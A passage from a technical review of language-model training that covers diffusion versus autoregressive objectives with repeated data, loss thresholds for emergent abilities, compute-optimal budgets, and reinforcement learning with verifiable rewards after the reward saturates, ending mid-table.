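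The choice of objective matters when a model trains on the same data repeatedly. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), autoregressive models did better at the amount of computation usually recommended for a single pass. With many more passes over the same data, diffusion models reached a lower validation loss at every dataset size tested, though they needed much more computation to do so.

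*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same crossover with closely matched training settings. It came earlier for larger models, and later with more or better data. One diffusion model with 1.7 billion weights overtook its causal counterpart in training runs of about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code. Another, with a billion weights, was trained on only a billion distinct tokens and scored over 56% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and over 33% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Guessing gives 25% on both.

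Researchers disagree about the cause. Ni and colleagues credit the freedom to predict tokens in any order, the extra computation per token and the constantly changing choice of hidden tokens. They found that adding noise to causal models helped but did not bring them level with diffusion models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to hiding tokens, which acts as regularisation. In its experiments, causal models with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay used repeated data at least as well as diffusion models did. If that is right, a developer can get most of the benefit without changing the order of prediction.

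*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* follows this route and looks for the parts of diffusion training that reduce overfitting in causal models. It describes a complete switch to diffusion models as impractical for now, because they need many steps to generate good text, handle texts of varying length awkwardly and lack mature software.

The objective and the stopping rule interact here. A patience rule based on validation loss would stop an ordinary causal model after relatively few passes over the data, when its loss starts to rise, but would let a diffusion model train for much longer. A comparison that trained both for the same small number of passes would miss the diffusion model's later advantage.

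### Errors traced to next-word prediction

The training objective may also leave traces in a finished model's mistakes. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks. GPT-4's results included:

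| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% (likely sentence as the answer) | 13% (unlikely sentence) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely sentence as the answer) | 53% (unlikely sentence) |
| Encode a sentence in a simple cipher | 21% (likely sentence as the input) | 11% (unlikely sentence) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (most common version) | 23% (rare version) |

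Each pair uses the same kind of task, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the results. The likelihood of the answer generally mattered more than that of the input. When a model has no clear prediction for a word, its training makes it more likely to choose the more common continuation, which would help with a likely sentence and hurt with an unlikely one.

McCoy and colleagues do not claim that models cannot do the harder versions. They mostly used plain prompts, and they note that asking a model to reason step by step can greatly improve its accuracy. The models they tested are also several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

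These results cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. The difference between common and rare versions of Pig Latin, for example, may reflect how many examples of each the training text contained. The models had also been trained further after pretraining, which McCoy and colleagues set aside because pretraining is much longer. To isolate the objective, researchers would have to train another model on the same text with a different objective, such as masked prediction, and check whether it made the same mistakes.

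## How falling prediction loss relates to new abilities in language models

A language model's pretraining loss is usually still falling when training ends, so choosing the length of the run also roughly sets the final loss. If some abilities appear only once the loss is low enough, a model whose training stops before then won't develop them.

### The last gains

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, Gwern Branwen argues that the last and smallest improvements in prediction matter most. The essay measures loss in bits per character, which is cross-entropy with logarithms to base 2, averaged over characters instead of tokens. It describes training roughly as follows:

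| Loss (bits per character) | What the model can do by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | Match the frequencies of letters and spaces |
| 3–4 | Spell words and use punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Predict which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Write some sentences that make sense |
| 1–2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Predict text as well as a person |

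The skills a language model learns later barely affect its average prediction loss. In "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on that choice, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Branwen estimates that contradictions, such as a character who dies and is alive again ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Once a model has mastered spelling and grammar, fixing most of its remaining errors would therefore require knowledge or reasoning.

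The early stages fit Belrose and colleagues' finding that Pythia models learn the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs. The later figures are estimates, and Branwen lists reasons for doubt. A model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or might need more text than exists. Models also learn shortcuts and memorised fragments most quickly, so brief training can leave a model with a low loss but without important abilities.

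Branwen took GPT-3 as evidence that the approach works in practice, because the model could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. According to the essay, GPT-3 had about half the loss of its predecessor, GPT-2 (1.73 against 3.3), but these figures are in different units. When both are calculated with natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this helps the argument, since the new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss than half.

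### Predicting text and writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has pointed out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page contains the line "1,022,117 = 1,009 × 1,013". Its writer could have started with the two primes and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first, so it has to find the factors to predict the rest reliably. The model can therefore keep lowering its loss by improving beyond the abilities of the people who wrote the text.

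Training may not produce an ability even if that ability would lower prediction loss. For example, few web pages contain factored numbers, so a model that cannot factor numbers has almost the same average loss as one that can.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) raised a similar doubt about the whole argument. The blogger accepted that more data and computing power would keep lowering the loss, and that a perfect predictor would have a large share of all human abilities, since it would have to continue advanced mathematics textbooks and debates between leading economists. But the abilities people care about might appear only when the loss falls by the last tiny fraction of a bit, which no affordable amount of training would achieve.

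nostalgebraist noted that GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, roughly matched a fine-tuned BERT-Large on most of the tasks compared, although BERT-Large is 500 times smaller. Either the prompts failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or its size had added little. Larger models may also score better partly because they are better at guessing which task a prompt is meant to set.

By the time the post appeared, nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it. The post predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and later models have far exceeded that prediction. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from lower prediction loss, because developers moved on from scaling up models and data to scaling up reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers (*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, 2026).

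### Emergence and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It concludes that researchers cannot predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the reported jumps came from how the models were scored. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument, a score that counts only perfect answers can seem to jump even if a model's chance of getting each step right rises smoothly. Schaeffer's team found mostly smooth curves when they replotted results with continuous measures, but allowed that some real jumps might exist.

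Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right | Loss per token (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.11 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.05 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.01 |

If a model predicted each token correctly 50% of the time, it would get only about one ten-token answer in a thousand entirely right, and a test with a few hundred questions would probably show no correct answers. As *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes, a few widely spaced points on a curve of whole-answer accuracy look like a sudden jump.

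If all-or-nothing scoring explained every sudden jump in ability, abilities would develop gradually and a developer could anticipate them, but stopping training early would still leave them much less reliable. If errors are independent, a model with 80% accuracy per token gets a whole ten-token answer right only about one time in nine, which is too rarely for most uses.

Test results can be hard to predict even when a model's underlying score improves smoothly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this difficulty in multiple-choice tests to the probability that models give to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 3% and a wrong option 2%, with the rest going to text that isn't one of the options. If more training raises these to 6% and 7%,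 the loss on the correct answer falls, but the model now chooses the wrong option.

One study measured how closely each question's score followed the computing power used in training. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. When the score compared that answer with the wrong options, the share fell to about 40%. The Brier score, another continuous measure, did not restore the relationship, so a smoother metric does not always make scores follow computing power closely.

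### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Some jumps remain under continuous metrics because models of the same size perform differently when trained from different random seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The runs still split when scored by the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer instead of exact-match accuracy.

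As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would instead see a jump wherever a model succeeded and the next smaller one had failed. Success did become possible abruptly, at two attention heads per layer or at three layers, depending on which the researchers varied, but most runs failed until the models were larger still.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion weights. They randomized the weights in its last attention layer and output layer, then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and questions from the MMLU exam set. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, one group still scored near zero, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture,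 every copy scored around 25% or better. The failed copies had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the jump reflects learning the format more than knowing the subjects.

The timing of an ability can also vary. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, using ten seeds for each size. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 or 410 million weights could do this by the end of training, but some smaller ones never could. The ability appeared at very different steps among models of the same size, and on average it appeared earlier in larger models.

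Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Patterns from 16 attention heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had much of what the task required. Stopping training there would still have left the model unable to do the task.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a middle position in the dispute, holding that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that others persist, including these splits between seeds.

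### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

The loss a language model reaches may be a better guide to its abilities than its size. Size is unreliable because a small model trained on more and better text can outperform a much larger one. LLaMA-13B, for example, outscored GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth as many weights.

An early test of this idea, from 2022, compared checkpoints of OPT language models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion weights. It compared them by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, perplexity predicted performance better than size or computing power did. Models with the same perplexity were improving on much the same tokens, whatever their size. Early in training, all the models learned to favour grammatical sentences even when the content was made up. Small models never got past this stage, while larger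 ones eventually gave the made-up sentences lower probabilities. This fits Branwen's order, in which grammar comes first.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared more than 30 models that they trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and another 28, with up to 6 billion weights, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. On 12 sets of tasks, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size or number of training tokens.

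On eight of the twelve test sets, including reading comprehension and everyday reasoning, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school mathematics test GSM8K. On these, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of about 9. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

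A threshold in loss would also look like a threshold in size. For a fixed amount of data, they use the standard formula

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where N is the number of weights, L∞ is the loss that no model can go below, and N₀ and α are constants. An ability with threshold η then needs at least N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) weights. If α is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5 above L∞, this is about 1,000 N₀. If the threshold is 0.4 above L∞, it is about 9,500 N₀, so a slightly lower threshold can require a much larger model.

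Du and colleagues checked whether their thresholds resulted from the scoring method. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct answer also stayed near chance until the loss reached 2.2. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier. But a model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models did no better than this until they reached the threshold.

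Another possible explanation is that the models first had to learn the multiple-choice format, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but the reading test RACE uses a similar format and had no threshold. The evidence is weaker for the mathematics problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match. Those answers take several steps, so exact-match scoring could partly explain the threshold, as in the ten-token example.

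The 2.2 figure applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer. A different corpus or tokenizer changes the loss even if the model's abilities stay the same. This matters for any rule that would apply one loss limit to several developers. Du and colleagues also say there is no guarantee that further thresholds exist at lower losses.

A model that has not reached the threshold for an ability may still have that ability in latent form. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning let smaller models use abilities they already had.

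An ability can also get worse while the loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested a Pythia model with 160 million weights on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80. Over the same period, its accuracy in choosing between the two names dropped below 50% and then recovered. Stopping the run during the dip would have produced a model that did worse than guessing at this task, and its average loss would not have shown the problem.

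### Many small steps in a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how abilities can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. They suppose that a network's knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the k-th most common skill is used with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and each skill saves the same amount of loss whenever it is used. After the network has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. With a = 1, this gives:

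| Skills learned | Removable loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

Going from 100 skills to 1,000 removes only about half a percent of the original loss. The model learns each skill suddenly, but the resulting drops in loss are too small and too numerous to see in the total. Real language models improve much more slowly than the model in this example, so rare skills would make up a larger share of their remaining loss.

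This model supports part of Branwen's argument, because a tiny fall in average loss can reflect hundreds of new skills. But it ranks skills by how often text uses them, whereas Branwen argues that the last gains require the most reasoning. Some rare skills may only require recalling an obscure fact.

Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills automatically. They found, tentatively, that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the power law that their theory requires. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) gives more direct evidence that a smooth overall loss curve can hide jumps. It splits the loss by training example and by direction of change in the weights, and finds groups of examples that improve together at particular moments.

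The order in which networks learn skills is less certain. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network can start learning one skill when it finishes learning another, and finds that this seems to fit published results better. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites checkpoints from language models that learned component tasks before tasks that combine them. If skills build on one another, stopping training before a model learns one skill could also keep it from learning others that depend on that skill.

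Average loss can also hide differences between kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained 255 models and compared their progress on different test sets. With more computing power, performance on different academic subjects became more equal, while the gaps between regional varieties of English changed depending on how many people speak each variety. Two models trained on different corpora could therefore have the same average loss but be weak in different areas.

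### Equal loss and unequal ability

Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss performed about equally well, but this does not always hold. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in masked tokens in artificial text. They generated the text by known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then trained a probe on each model's features to identify the hidden grammatical categories behind a sentence.

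| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that deliberately made the features less useful | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| A table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of probabilities predicts the text perfectly, but it was the least useful for both tasks. Ordinary training had produced features that contained more information than the predictions required.

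Accuracy also kept rising after the loss had levelled off, by 1.6 percentage points on one kind of artificial text and 4.0 on another. A patience rule based on the loss would have stopped training before these gains. Liu and colleagues attribute them to noise in training. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model gets uneven feedback, which keeps its weights moving. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this movement leads towards regions where the loss is flatter, as Ishida and colleagues had suggested for flooding. In their experiments, models in flatter regions did better on the later tasks.

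These differences were largest when the loss was close to its minimum, which large models trained on real text do not normally reach. That may be why Du and colleagues did not see them. Later evidence also supports a close link between loss and ability when models share the same pretraining data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work in which such models had the same capabilities at the same loss, even with different sizes, architectures and tokenizers.

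The link between loss and ability weakens when the data change. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed results on 46 tasks and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, measuring loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training corpora seemed better at a given loss.

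A low loss can even hide a wrong answer. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved this for transformers that copy strings of 0s and 1s. The proof covers most common ways of encoding token positions, and it assumes that the model always outputs its most likely token. It has three steps:

1. Suppose the model can copy every beginning of some endless string correctly and confidently.
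2. In a long enough input, changing one bit barely affects the model's predictions, so it outputs the original string again and gets the changed bit wrong.
3. The loss is an average over the whole string, so one error adds very little to it.

Suppose a model copying a 1,000-bit string gives the correct bit a probability of 0.999 at 999 positions and 0.001 at the other. It has copied the string wrongly, but its average loss is only about 0.008. Averaging also weakens the training signal that would correct the mistake. In tests on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model, as strings of zeros grew longer, their loss became nearly the same as that of the same strings ending in a 1. The models continued to copy the zeros but became very unlikely to produce the final 1.

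This proof shows that particular failures must exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text. A second experiment is closer to the choice a developer faces when deciding which checkpoint to keep. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to detect whether strings of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of 1s, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, checkpoints with lower loss were nearly always more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, meaning that checkpoints with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses on those strings, so a developer who chose the one with the lowest loss would have discarded it.

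### Training budgets as stopping rules

Developers often choose the fixed token budget for a language model with a formula such as

L = ε + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited model, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. Since computing power limits N × D, a developer has to trade one against the other.

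A compute-optimal budget is the combination that gives the lowest loss. It usually stops a model while its loss is still falling, because the same computing power would lower the loss further in a larger model. Suppose a model with a billion weights has trained on 20 billion tokens, its model term is 0.4 and its data term is 0.5, and both exponents are 0.3. A developer with 150 times as much computing power could use it in either of these ways:

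| Use of the computing power | Model term | Data term | Loss above ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, 150 times the tokens | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| About 12 times the weights and 12 times the tokens | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The larger model reaches a lower loss, but it takes more compute every time someone uses it. Developers therefore often train small models far beyond the compute-optimal point of about 20 tokens per weight.

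Advice on how to divide computing power between model size and data has also changed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues recount that an influential 2020 analysis recommended increasing model size much faster than data, which left early large models undertrained. A 2022 analysis found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details such as how researchers counted weights and adjusted the learning rate. Early models therefore stopped at a higher loss than was possible with the same computing power, partly because of how researchers had run their smaller experiments.

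Du and colleagues' results suggest that a compute-optimal budget can end training before some abilities appear. At 20 tokens per weight, a model with six billion weights would stop after 120 billion tokens. In their experiments, models of this size trained on up to 500 billion tokens were still close to chance on the exam and mathematics tests, while the one trained on 3 trillion eventually did better.

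Longer training cannot lower the part of the loss caused by a model's limited size, so an ability that requires a lower loss than a small model can reach would need a larger model or better data. Very long pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune, as Springer and colleagues found with OLMo-1B.

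## Reinforcement learning after the reward has saturated

Much of the training after pretraining uses reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes its own answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The reward saturates once the model gets every training problem right. The gradient of the usual RLVR objective is then zero, whereas cross-entropy always has some gradient left, even when the model gets every training example right.

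### How a group of answers produces a signal

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, set out the most popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets an advantage:

A = (r − r̄)/σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

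Suppose the model writes eight answers and seven are right. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.125/0.33, or 0.38, and the wrong one has −0.875/0.33, or −2.65.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
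| 8 | 0 | – |

(Some versions calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives 0.35 and −2.47 for seven right answers.)

When all eight answers in a group are right, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The perceptron rule likewise changes the weights only after a mistake. But a language model samples its answers at random, so it can still make mistakes on a problem it nearly always solves. If it succeeds 99% of the time, about one in 13 groups of eight contains an error, and a lone error gets a large negative advantage. The model can therefore still receive occasional strong updates when its training accuracy looks saturated.

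### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case of this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematical language model with 1.5 billion weights, on one problem at a time. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight answers per copy, or 1,024 answers in all.

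One of the problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The model could already solve most of it and usually went wrong only at the end, when finding the cube root of 2,048. Training on another problem, in geometry, raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems.

Training accuracy on each of the two problems saturated before step 100, but test scores kept rising. The average over six mathematics tests rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540 of training on the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 of training on the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalisation.

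The model began to overfit only after about 1,400 training steps on the sail problem, or some 1.4 million sampled answers, when it started mixing the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. But its answers to test questions stayed readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500 at step 1,860.

The updates seem to continue because the model still makes rare mistakes. The training objective included a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over next tokens. The bonus encourages varied answers, a few of which are wrong, so some groups still have non-zero advantages. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling answers more randomly added another 0.8.

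Rewarding varied answers cannot be the full explanation, because training on the entropy bonus alone soon made the model's output random. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model tries new ways of reasoning, and that the reward penalises those that make it fail a problem it could already solve. They have not tested this directly.

They also distinguish the effect from grokking, because removing weight decay made almost no difference, while removing the reward-based part of the objective eliminated most of the gain. This rules out weight decay as the cause, but it is weaker evidence that the effect differs from grokking in general, since Kumar and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues both produced grokking without weight decay.

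### How much of the gain is formatting

The checking program accepts an answer only if the model puts it in a box. The untrained model often failed to do this, partly because it repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Rewarding any answer the program could read, right or wrong, raised the MATH500 score to about 65%. Most of the headline improvement therefore required no information about which answers were correct.

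Formatting does not account for the later gains, however. During training on the sail problem, the share of MATH500 answers with a box levelled off by step 60:

| Step | Answers with a box | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% |

The rise after step 60 is only 4.2 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that with two independent samples of 200 answers and accuracy near 90%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a 1-point gain could easily be chance. The same calculation for 500 questions at about 72% accuracy gives a standard error of 2.8 points, so this table alone is modest evidence of improvement after step 60. Comparing the two checkpoints question by question would be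 more sensitive. The 9.9-point gain from the geometry problem is harder to attribute to chance.

The effect also varied between models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.5 points on average from training on the sail problem, and nearly all of its runs began to decline before step 200. A Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model began to decline after about 100 steps of training on one problem, but improved for longer when trained on four or 16.

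### Gains from random rewards

Qwen models can improve even when the reward is meaningless, which makes their gains from training on a single problem harder to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The same training often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

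They attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. This could favour habits the model already has. Qwen, for example, often reasons by writing code without running it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of its answers containing such code from 65% to over 90%.

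Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains instead to Qwen having seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen never did so on a newer test. When they trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised answers.

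Chen and colleagues also found gains from random rewards in Llama models, so memorised questions cannot be the whole explanation. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, concludes that the dispute remains open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

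*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B by training both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage that uses more selective data. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5.

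One run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0% and accounts for most of that checkpoint's average gain. Random rewards are therefore an unreliable way to improve a model. But the run shows that 500 updates with no information about correctness can sometimes bring out an ability that the model rarely used. The test problems were newly generated, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

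Qwen's generalisation after saturation may also consist largely of existing abilities becoming easier to use. Wang and colleagues themselves conclude that the pretrained model could already reason, since one problem can teach it almost nothing new. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training, before anyone claims that it improved reasoning. With the sail problem and a solution in its prompt, the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.4% on MATH500, close to the 79.2% it reached after training on that problem. The gap was wider for the 1.5-billion-weight model, which scored 59.0% with the prompt and 72.8% after training.

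### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

A model that becomes more reliable can also become less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems that the model solves only occasionally. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model better at one and worse at the other:

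| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After | 60% | 0.01% | 30% | 51% |

Ordinary accuracy nearly doubles, but the model almost loses the ability to solve problem B. This pattern of rising pass@1 and falling pass@k at large k is called diversity collapse.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, with eight answers per problem. Accuracy on validation problems levelled off at around 72% after epoch 5, while success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%. On two harder tests, continuing from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

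They attribute the loss to training on problems the model can already solve. If the model gets one of eight answers right, and that reflects its true success rate, it is already almost certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model's probability on a few solutions. By the end of training, the model got at least seven of eight answers right on 64% of the problems, up from 16%.

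One success shows slightly less than the argument implies. A model with a success rate of 0.5% has about a 4% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 on that problem is only 72%. Chen and colleagues allow for this in their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which estimates the range of success rates that could have produced the observed results. With the settings they tested, problems with zero, one, two and three right answers get weights of about 6, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and problems with four or more have no effect on training.

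With this method, pass@256 matched or exceeded the starting model's on all four tests. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3%, was on a test with only 30 questions, so the method solved three more problems. But on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, its pass@1 (accuracy on a single attempt) was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

A simpler remedy is to stop earlier. The next table shows results on OlympiadBench for a version of RLVR that gives less weight to right answers:

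| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% |
| 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% |
| 10 epochs | 37.3% | 74.9% |
| 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first five epochs, when pass@256 fell by only about a point. Over the next 15 epochs, pass@1 rose another 2.2 points, while pass@256 fell another 3.7.

These results are compatible with post-saturation generalisation. Wang and colleagues reported late gains in ordinary accuracy, mostly on a smaller model and with an entropy bonus, and did not track pass@k at large k. Their run on 1,209 problems showed no significant improvement after step 1,000, although training accuracy was still rising. Continued gains from training on one problem after it is solved therefore do not imply that longer training on a large set will help.

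### Turning solved problems back into a signal

As models improve, they answer more of their training problems correctly on every attempt, so the advantages for those problems are all zero. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such problems useful again. They selected 4,300 mathematics problems that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts, then trained two Qwen3 models on those problems alone.

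In their most successful method, the model writes six answers normally and two after an instruction to produce a wrong solution. The group then has six right answers with advantages of about 0.58 and two wrong ones with about −1.73. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, general reasoning and following instructions:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
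| Ordinary GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Right solutions with only the final answer changed | 27.70 | 33.38 |
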